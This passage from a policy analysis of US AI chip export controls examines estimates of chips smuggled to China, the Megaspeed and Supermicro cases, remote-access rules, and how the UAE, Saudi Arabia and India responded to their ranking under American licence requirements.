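The closest parallel to AI chips is how sellers react. Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to four listed countries in November 2026, going further than the licence rule required, much as banks go further than the grey list requires. If data centre investors behave like banks, some projects that leave Malaysia or Thailand will not return when BIS removes the licence requirement.

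Grey-listed countries have a clearer way off the list, however. Each agrees to an action plan with deadlines. After it finishes the plan, inspectors visit and FATF's members decide whether to remove it, as they did for Algeria and Namibia in June 2026 (FATF 2026). BIS has published no such plan for the five countries it listed in November. But a grey-listed country has no other international banking system of comparable size to turn to, while a country that loses American chips can at least ask to buy from Huawei.

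## Enforcement records and estimates of diverted chips

BIS put five countries on its November 2026 list because of the risk of diversion. How fair the list is depends partly on how many chips smugglers have sent to China, and through which countries. Researchers have estimated the total from court papers, press investigations and trade statistics, but nobody has an exact count.

### How many chips have reached China

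The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. Its researchers ran a simulation many times, drawing each unknown, such as the size of a typical order, from a range of plausible values. The results ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable.

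*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research institute Epoch AI, gives the newest estimate. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first took alleged cases on the exporting side, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, giving about 700,000. The two results overlap, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI also took its seller figures for 2024 from CNAS, so the broad agreement between the two organisations' estimates is weaker support than it looks.

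Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up the known cases. Drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 per cent of diverted computing power, but it allowed for 10 to 80 per cent. If 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, about 190,000 at 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

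Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power at the low end of Epoch AI's range of estimates, a third at the median and more than half at the high end.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence on possible smuggling through Malaysia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap would pay for roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest US smuggling case. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as how each treats goods in transit, and the server category includes machines without controlled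 chips.

Researchers who trace individual shipments find far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS said this total almost certainly understated the true volume because it counted only chips named in the documents.

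| Source | Basis | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Simulation from reported cases | 2024 | About 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | Simulation from alleged cases and the Chinese resale market | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Juniewicz | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures | 2024–2025 | About $3.2 billion |
| C4ADS | Shipments traced one by one | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million |

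### Prosecutions

The cases on Epoch AI's list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of that comes from two cases, the American prosecution of employees of the US server maker Supermicro and the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company.

By April 2026 the Justice Department had indicted several Supermicro employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse them of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that they say passed most of the machines on to China. The indictment identifies only $510 million of servers as reaching China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. No court has ruled on the accusations.

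The other American cases are much smaller. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China. A case against ALX Solutions involves about 1,600 H100s, and a third, which Epoch AI labels the Janford Realtor case, involves 400 of the older A100s. Together they come to about 3,500 H100-equivalents, a fortieth of the Supermicro case. If prosecutors had missed the Supermicro case, smuggling would look like a minor problem in American court records.

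Singapore also charged three people with fraud in February 2025 over servers that the media linked to Nvidia chips. Prosecutors later put the value of the transactions at $390 million. The charges came 21 months before BIS listed Singapore as a diversion risk.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed was founded in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was its managing director from March to November 2023. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, has owned all of Megaspeed since November 2023. Bloomberg described Megaspeed as a Chinese gaming spin-off that became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025.

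Those imports contained at least 136,000 processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted and estimated them at 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the 2025 framework would have allocated to Malaysia over three years. The gap is suspicious but does not prove diversion, because the missing chips could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI's model also includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

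The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to an official timeline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents and local law enforcement inspected a site in Singapore that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has its own investigation, and both investigations were still open in late November 2026.

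The public paid little attention until that month, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that US officials are also investigating possible espionage, and that China called the claims "groundless". Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it did "lawful business". It has hired an American law firm to count its processors and review its compliance.

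Hours after Huang's return, BIS filed a rule, due for publication on 25 November, adding Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List. Foreign organisations on the list need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The six are Swiftdata, three Malaysian companies, a Thai subsidiary and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian firms. BIS will presume denial of any application to supply the listed companies. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not say that any diversion had occurred. A week earlier, BIS had also listed five countries on the basis of a risk it did not have to prove.

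The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees suspect that officials mishandled the case. They asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department. They asked for documents and answers by 1 December. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

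The most important point for the middle powers is how a scandal about one company affected their rank. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia affair. Indonesia and Brazil are also on the list, although none of the seven companies is in either country.

### Diversion and renting

Renting a chip, unlike smuggling it, leaves it with an owner who bought it legally. In 2025, Malaysia's government looked into a report that engineers from a Chinese company had used Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres to build AI models, according to Fortune (2025). If the report was accurate, China gained computing power without importing the chips.

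Epoch AI left chip rentals out of its estimate because US rules generally permitted them, subject to screening against sanctions lists and limits on certain end uses. A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad, which involves neither smuggling them into China nor renting them.

| Arrangement | Where the chip is | Legal status before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to China without a licence | China | Illegal |
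| Chips bought by a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Malaysia | Licence required according to BIS, but officials disagreed |
| Chips rented from a Malaysian owner by a Chinese company | Malaysia | Widely treated as lawful |

After BIS confirmed in May 2026 that subsidiaries needed licences, Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). If they had, Chinese firms may have legally bought Nvidia's newest chips abroad without licences.

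The weight of the evidence favours the data centre owners over BIS in the dispute over whether renting was legal before November. BIS had twice said that cloud computing was outside its rules, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that it took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server but could not download. When BIS announced the November rule, it spoke of "aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on shipments, which suggests that the two had differed. The chairman of the House China committee also called the old position a loophole, which implies that the law allowed renting.

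So a government that welcomed data centres with Chinese customers before November 2026 was not tolerating smuggling, and estimates of rented computing power should not count against it. But renting affects the incentive to smuggle, because a Chinese developer that could rent chips in Malaysia had less reason to pay a smuggler. Now that a data centre needs a licence to rent to such a developer on any scale, the premium on smuggled chips may rise.

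### Whether diversion moves when a country is listed

According to the Carnegie Endowment in May 2025, BIS imposed controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smuggling then appeared in South-east Asia. If Washington listed countries there, it said, smuggling would probably shift again, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America". If smugglers simply move, each new listing under a ranking policy punishes one host country while the smuggling continues in another.

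Some trade figures fit the first half of the sequence. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The rise began around the time of the 2023 rule. But companies were also building data centres in Malaysia, demand for AI servers was growing everywhere, and some buyers rushed to import before the 2025 framework took effect. The figures cover all computers, including those that stayed in Malaysian data centres and so were not diverted.

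Diversion could also have moved only if there was a good deal of it in the Gulf or Central Asia to begin with. An earlier CNAS analysis, from late 2023, suggested that relatively few chips were being smuggled at the time. None of the estimates above shows a flow through the Gulf that shrank after BIS listed the region. Epoch AI's median estimate rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and BIS put no new country under controls in those two years. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to the US ban on sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in the three months after the ban. Controls on China itself seem to have affected smuggling more than controls on the countries the chips pass through.

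The forecast about India is harder to judge. C4ADS found shipments through India, Malaysia and Vietnam by 2025. Exporters had needed a licence for Vietnam since the 2023 rule, because it was in group D:1, but not for India or Malaysia. Smugglers were therefore already using both listed and unlisted countries, which makes it easy for them to shift volume when one closes. It also means that chips turning up in India next year would not show that a new route had opened. C4ADS relied largely on South-east Asian trade data, so it was unlikely to find routes elsewhere. BIS's decision to list Brazil shows that officials share Carnegie's worry about Latin America, but none of the studies above traces chips through Brazil.

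The November rule allows a better test. Researchers could repeat Juniewicz's calculation of the gap for Malaysia for every country through which chips might be diverted, and compare the two years before the listing with the two years after. If the gap narrowed for Malaysia and Thailand and widened by a similar amount for India and the Philippines, diversion would have moved there. If it narrowed everywhere, the more likely cause would be that China has been able to buy H200s legally since January 2026.

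### Who gains and who pays

Chinese developers want American chips because they perform better and have more mature software. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models that Chinese organisations had developed on their own and whose hardware was known. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. Smuggled servers can sell for 50% more than the manufacturer's price, or for double. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker sold about $50 million of hardware for $103 million.

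CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all US export controls. Penalties could be far higher than the profits, exceeding $200 million in each of several cases from 2024, but only if BIS catches the violators. A manufacturer earns the same revenue from a chip that ends up in China as from one that stays in Malaysia, at least until it comes under investigation.

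Data centre owners who rented to Chinese companies earned lawful income for years but now need a licence to keep earning it on any scale. Owners who never had a Chinese customer are also hurt, because lenders and suppliers cannot easily tell the two groups apart. By 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, work had stopped on about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, according to bankers cited in Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Trump then said on 20 November that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which gave investors more reason to wait, though he gave no details and, by his own account, had not briefed his officials.

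Host governments gained investment and a place in the AI industry from the data centre boom, but almost nothing from smuggled chips, which passed through while brokers kept the profits. Yet under a country listing, a Malaysian hospital must now apply for a licence because of what other companies did. The Entity List puts the burden on the companies under suspicion, but BIS has to find them first, and it listed Megaspeed about two years after starting its investigation.

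### Tolerated or missed

The November rule threatens governments that "tolerate evasion", so a host government needs to be able to show that it did not. Enforcement records are poor evidence of whether it did. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they stopped another shipment there, worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Malaysia had introduced a permit rule for such shipments in 2025 under American pressure.

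The two seizures together come to less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025. The share could be this small because Malaysia deliberately let nearly everything through, but it could also be because smuggling had shrunk by 2026 or because the gap overstates it. Customs officers will also miss a lot when they have no reason to open a crate. More seizures next year could mean better inspections or more smuggling.

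Officials also publish little about what they find. In the October case, they did not disclose where the servers came from or where they were going (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*), so outsiders cannot tell whether the shipment was bound for China.

A government's response to a specific warning is more informative. Singapore's officers joined the BIS inspection in June 2025, and its prosecutors had already brought the $390 million fraud case, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate tolerance. Megaspeed remained in business there for another 17 months, but the United States did not blacklist it during that time either, so the delay does not prove that Singapore tolerated diversion.

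## Case evidence from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have needed American licences for AI chips since November 2023, so their companies and governments have had three years to respond to a requirement that BIS enforced. The two countries started with the same rank for AI chips, and BIS has since promoted only the UAE.

### G42 and its Chinese partners

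G42, the company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, used to hold stakes in Chinese technology firms and run Huawei equipment in its data centres. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* draws on a research visit to the country in late 2024. A senior G42 representative told the researchers that the company sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023, the month the licence requirement took effect. Another said that G42 had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen workers remove Huawei equipment.

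The timing suggests that the licence requirement mattered, but American officials were also pressing G42 directly and had openly criticised its links to Chinese military and intelligence firms. G42 might therefore have had to choose between the United States and China even if BIS had never listed the UAE.

G42's break with China was in part a smaller sacrifice than it looked. A G42 representative admitted that much of the Chinese hardware had already lost a lot of its value. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese stakes had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. If so, the break would be fairly easy to reverse. CSIS found it odd that China had not complained in public, since it had retaliated when other countries removed its equipment. CSIS thought the Chinese and Emirati governments might have a quiet understanding.

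Other Emirati companies continued to work with both Chinese and American firms. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed an agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks and data centres in February 2024, and eight months later it announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. As of 2021, e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. A senior official told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for sensitive technology, but only in "that isolated part of our economy".

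G42 and e& were subject to the same country listing, but only G42, which badly needed controlled chips, broke with Huawei. The licence requirement seems to have changed the behaviour of the company applying for chips much more than that of the country as a whole.

### Slow licences and a very large campus

Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, but chips followed slowly. In September 2024, Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) reported that Washington had approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 earlier that year and that the company was only beginning to install them. The US government reportedly licensed H100s for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE late in 2024. Emirati officials told CSIS that they accepted the security reasons for the controls but were frustrated by how Washington applied them and how it classified their country.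 The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, but BIS left it in the missile-technology group, D:4, for almost two more years.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 is leading construction, with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as partners. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Cipher Brief reported that the White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not disclosed crucial details and might not have settled them yet.

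G42 then waited six months for permission to buy, and advertised its security during the talks. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes data centres that screen customers, staff and visitors, employ no Chinese nationals, and monitor computing use for signs that a customer is training a dangerously large model. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst, suggested that "bandwidth issues" in the Trump administration might explain the delay. If so, better security would not have brought the licences sooner. Microsoft received its licence for the UAE in early November 2025, about two weeks before G42 did.

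### Humain and the Saudi agreement

According to the European Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Trump's AI thaw*, the 2023 rule halted or delayed flagship projects in both countries. The analysis also says that Gulf states had often built their ties with China because Washington hesitated to work with them on advanced technology. US hesitation may therefore have helped create some of the ties that BIS later cited as a reason for caution.

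Saudi Arabia launched a national AI company, Humain, in May 2025, the month of Trump's visit. Nvidia agreed to supply it with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain*. Humain still needed US government approval to receive them.

Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* gives a rare account of the chip negotiations between the United States and Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department and the National Security Council represented the United States, and the communications ministry, the state data authority and Humain represented Saudi Arabia. They negotiated over where the chips would be stored, who could use them and what network they would join. The Americans banned Chinese equipment from the data centres. The Saudis accepted safeguards but refused some arrangements on grounds of technological sovereignty.

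The United States approved Nvidia chip sales to the Saudi AI firm Humain in November 2025, while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was in Washington. Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* reports that he also secured F-35 fighter jets and a civil nuclear agreement on the visit. Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install up to 600,000 chips over three years, and Humain said it would expand into data centres in the United States, according to The Daily Tribune's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales*. Humain also planned a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Elon Musk's company xAI. Humain's first Nvidia chips arrived that December.

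So much was negotiated in one week that nobody outside the talks can tell what Saudi Arabia gave in return for the chips and what it gave for the jets.

### How large the approvals were

On 19 November 2025, the United States authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100, so each company could buy up to about 2.1 billion TPP.

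| Quantity | TPP | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the country allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 framework: country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1 |
| The same, doubled for security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 2 |
| November 2025 approval, each company | 2.1 billion | 133,000 | 2.7 |
| 2025 framework: one approved local company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 6.4 |
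| G42's reported share of the UAE deal, per year | 6 billion | 380,000 | 7.6 |
| UAE's reported total, per year | 30 billion | 1.9 million | 38 |

The last two rows assume that every chip is a GB300. The Washington Examiner rates the related GB200 at only 2.5 H100s. At that rate, each approval would equal 87,500 H100-equivalents, still 1.75 times the allocation.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* said G42 was set to receive vastly more computing power than the 2025 framework would have allowed. The planned quantities support this claim, but the first approval supports it less clearly. If G42 had qualified as a national validated end user, its quota would have reached 270,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, twice what Washington approved in November 2025. The approval covered only about a third of G42's reported yearly share and 6 per cent of what Humain hoped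 to install.

Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which it said BIS was discussing with the companies. It did not publish the requirements, so outsiders cannot compare them with the framework's detailed guidelines.

### The UAE's promotion

By July 2026 the first chips under the May 2025 agreement had reached the UAE, according to its ambassador in Washington. On 10 July, BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, and that neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel is in the group.

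Under the Federal Register text, Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) can receive AI chips without a licence. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies, so most of them still need a licence. Other companies can ask BIS for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, taking account of their compliance record. Emirati companies therefore have a defined way to earn better treatment, though BIS has set no threshold for approval.

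The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the companies must either become American by then or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. BIS also said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun heads.

BIS justified the promotion by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its role as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and its investments in the United States, worth over $1 trillion. The only reasons that concerned what happens to a chip after delivery were the country's export controls, which BIS praised, and the BIS officer who works there with the local authorities.

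### The war with Iran

Before the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, Gulf governments hoped that AI investment would help protect them. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies", according to Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*. When BIS eased the chip rules, it credited the UAE with a "key role" in the American operation, so military help also seems to have earned the UAE access to chips.

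The same war has made the chips harder to use. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expected companies to be slow to invest and build in the region while the fighting lasted. They also thought G42 lacked the talent and capacity of the big American cloud companies. In October, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's AI plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia profits from those plans, and Berry's statement does not rule out delays.

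A month later, the Gulf was worried about Nvidia's leadership crisis. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, described the region's projects as a huge bet on the company. Humain has also ordered from AMD and Groq, but these are American companies too, so this does little to reduce its dependence on Washington.

### What each side gave and kept

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
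|---|---|---|
| Chinese technology given up | G42's Chinese stakes and Huawei hardware | Chinese equipment in the data centres that house the American chips |
| Security terms | Staff screening, monitoring of computing use, reports to BIS | Safeguards and reports to BIS |
| Investment in the US | MGX's stake in the Stargate data centre project; G42 and MGX money in American AI firms | Humain data centres |
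| Received from Washington | Chips, then licence-free access for approved buyers | Chips, with a licence still required |
| Kept | Huawei and Alibaba Cloud in the local market; Chinese ties in 5G, drones and military technology | Freedom from terms it considered a threat to its sovereignty |

Washington also offered to make investing in the United States easier. The White House was working on a fast-track scheme for screening foreign investors that would probably help Gulf state funds, according to the research institute AGSI.

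The UAE kept much of its relationship with China. Its government valued non-oil trade between the two countries at $82 billion in 2023, 34 per cent more than in 2021, and China remained its largest trading partner. Gulf investors are also backing French technology. MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. Leber and colleagues see these investments as a sign of interest in keeping options outside the American and Chinese systems.

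### Why the November 2026 list left out the Gulf

None of the five countries BIS added in November 2026 was a Gulf state. Saudi Arabia already needed licences and the UAE had had its own arrangement since July, so their omission was not a sign of trust.

Saudi Arabia may now be worse off than Malaysia in one respect. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States as part of the new requirement for the five countries. If the exemption applies only to those countries, an American cloud company can install chips in Johor without a licence but needs one in Riyadh.

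The rule's control on rented computing power applies worldwide, including in the Gulf. In August, Leber and colleagues warned that lifting the UAE's licences had also removed the limits on Chinese remote access, because BIS had imposed those limits through the licences. The November control largely closes that gap. BIS placed it in part 744 of the export regulations, and under the July rule a company's approved status does not override part 744. G42 therefore needs a licence to supply Chinese customers above the rule's threshold. That threshold is about 0.6 per cent of the computing power that Washington approved for G42 in 2025.

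### Conditional access or a bought exemption

Supporters of the Gulf deals can point out that G42 sold its Chinese stakes and scrapped its Huawei hardware before it received large numbers of chips. In early 2025, CSIS judged that selling chips with conditions had worked on the UAE for the time being, though it advised caution about the country's wider ambitions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent for AI deals.

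Leber and colleagues are much more critical of the 2026 promotion. They say the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia, and that the conditions BIS attached to earlier shipments no longer apply. In their view, the administration gave up control over computing power for very little in return. They add that a change of leadership in Washington could undo the decision.

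Other critics suspect that private interests influenced US chip policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the "UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had also used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. These connections are grounds for suspicion, but they do not show that anyone granted chip access in return.

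Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that raising the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Leber and colleagues accept part of this argument because American ownership of G42 would give Washington more oversight of the company.

In November 2025 the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received identical approvals, although G42 had spent two years cutting its Chinese ties and Humain was six months old, so good conduct cannot explain the size of the approvals. Wealth and promises to invest in the United States cannot explain the UAE's promotion either, because Saudi Arabia had both and still needs licences. The UAE had also offered a larger record of investment, military help against Iran and, by BIS's account, better export controls.

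The early evidence fits conditional access, at least for one company. The events of 2025 and 2026 look more like negotiation, with terms that depended on what each government could offer. In either case, there could have been a real threat behind the talks, since neither country could get the chips without Washington's consent.

What BIS does at G42's April 2027 deadline should provide better evidence. If it extends the company's approval while Emirati investors still control G42 and its security terms remain unpublished, the case that the exemption was bought will be stronger. If it lets the approval lapse, other governments will have reason to take American conditions seriously.

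## Case evidence from India

India has never faced an enforced limit on AI chips. Its case therefore shows how a government and its industry react to a low rank that has not yet harmed them, and whether such a rank is enough to prompt a chip programme.

### A trusted partner in the middle tier

India's standing in other parts of US export law had been rising for years. An earlier BIS rule removed the country from groups D:2, D:3 and D:4. In August 2018 BIS moved it from A:6 to A:5, which let exporters use a standing exception for sensitive goods more often. According to the Federal Register, BIS cited India's status as a Major Defense Partner and its admission to three of the four multilateral export control regimes, all but the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

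These changes kept India out of the 2023 chip rule, which applied to the Gulf states through their D:4 listing but exempted every country in A:5. They did not get India into the top tier in January 2025, because BIS drew up a new list for that tier. A:5 had 37 members after India joined and the top tier included 18 allies, so at least 19 A:5 members were left out.

BIS announced the framework at an awkward time. A week earlier, on 6 January 2025, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was in New Delhi, and the White House said the two countries were continuing to "forge a strategic technology partnership".

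Indian officials said little in public at first. Unnamed sources said several ministries were "evaluating the impact", according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025). Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little effect in the short term but worried that uncertainty over licences would hold back large projects. He also noted that exporters had 120 days to comply, long enough for the incoming Trump administration to change the rule.

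Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian computer company HCL, was angrier, telling Digital Terminal that the restrictions brought back "the old licensing regime". India needed the US government's permission for its Cray supercomputer in 1987, and people of Chowdhry's generation in the industry remember it.

### How the cap compared with India's purchases

Analysts disagreed about whether India would ever have reached its allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. The Carnegie Endowment thought it would do so quickly. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that an American chip executive said the same at a meeting of officials, companies and experts in New Delhi in April 2025. The executive, whose company had an obvious interest in saying so, reasoned that newer chips count for more, so about 17,000 of them would use up the allocation.

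The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bangalore, took the opposite view. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, pointed out that the government planned to deploy only 10,000 to 18,000 AI chips. After BIS abandoned the framework, the institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* concluded that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for several years.

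The usual figure of 50,000 H100s for India's allocation is right, because the technical notes to the US control list exclude sparsity, a technique that lets AI chips skip multiplications by zero, from the calculation of TPP. A third reading, which counts sparsity, would have halved the allocation. Nvidia advertises the H100 at twice its normal speed with sparsity, and IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from a defence think tank in New Delhi, noted that US regulations use the highest speed a manufacturer claims. On that basis an H100 might have a TPP of about 31,700, and India's allocation would cover only 25,000 of them. IDSA also thought that most middle-tier countries needed less computing power than the framework allowed them.

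India's purchases mostly support the Takshashila view. The government's main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion at the time) over five years. The government invites companies to bid to supply computing power instead of owning the chips itself, and it subsidises the price for start-ups and researchers.

In the first round, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Sahdev's *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) reports that the total had passed 38,000 by August 2026 and that users paid about 65 rupees an hour. The chips range from Intel's Gaudi 2 to the H200, so converting them to H100 equivalents is rough. If the average chip matches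 an H100, the programme would have used about three quarters of the country allocation.

The mission might not have used any of the quota, because the framework let each company buy 1,700 H100-equivalents a year outside it without a licence. Fourteen suppliers buying that much for three years would have reached 71,400, nearly twice what the mission has gathered. But some suppliers are much larger than others, so the biggest would have needed licences or approval as national validated end users.

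Demand has been weaker than supply. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Spread over 38,000 chips, that is about 245 hours each, or ten days of continuous use. The figure may exclude some computing for the 20 Indian models the government is also backing. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" in India.

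In late 2026, India's problem is finding customers for the chips it has. The government is inviting bids for 10,000 more and will itself buy five years of time on them. At the average price from the first three rounds, using all 10,000 around the clock for five years would cost about 50 billion rupees, almost half the mission's original budget.

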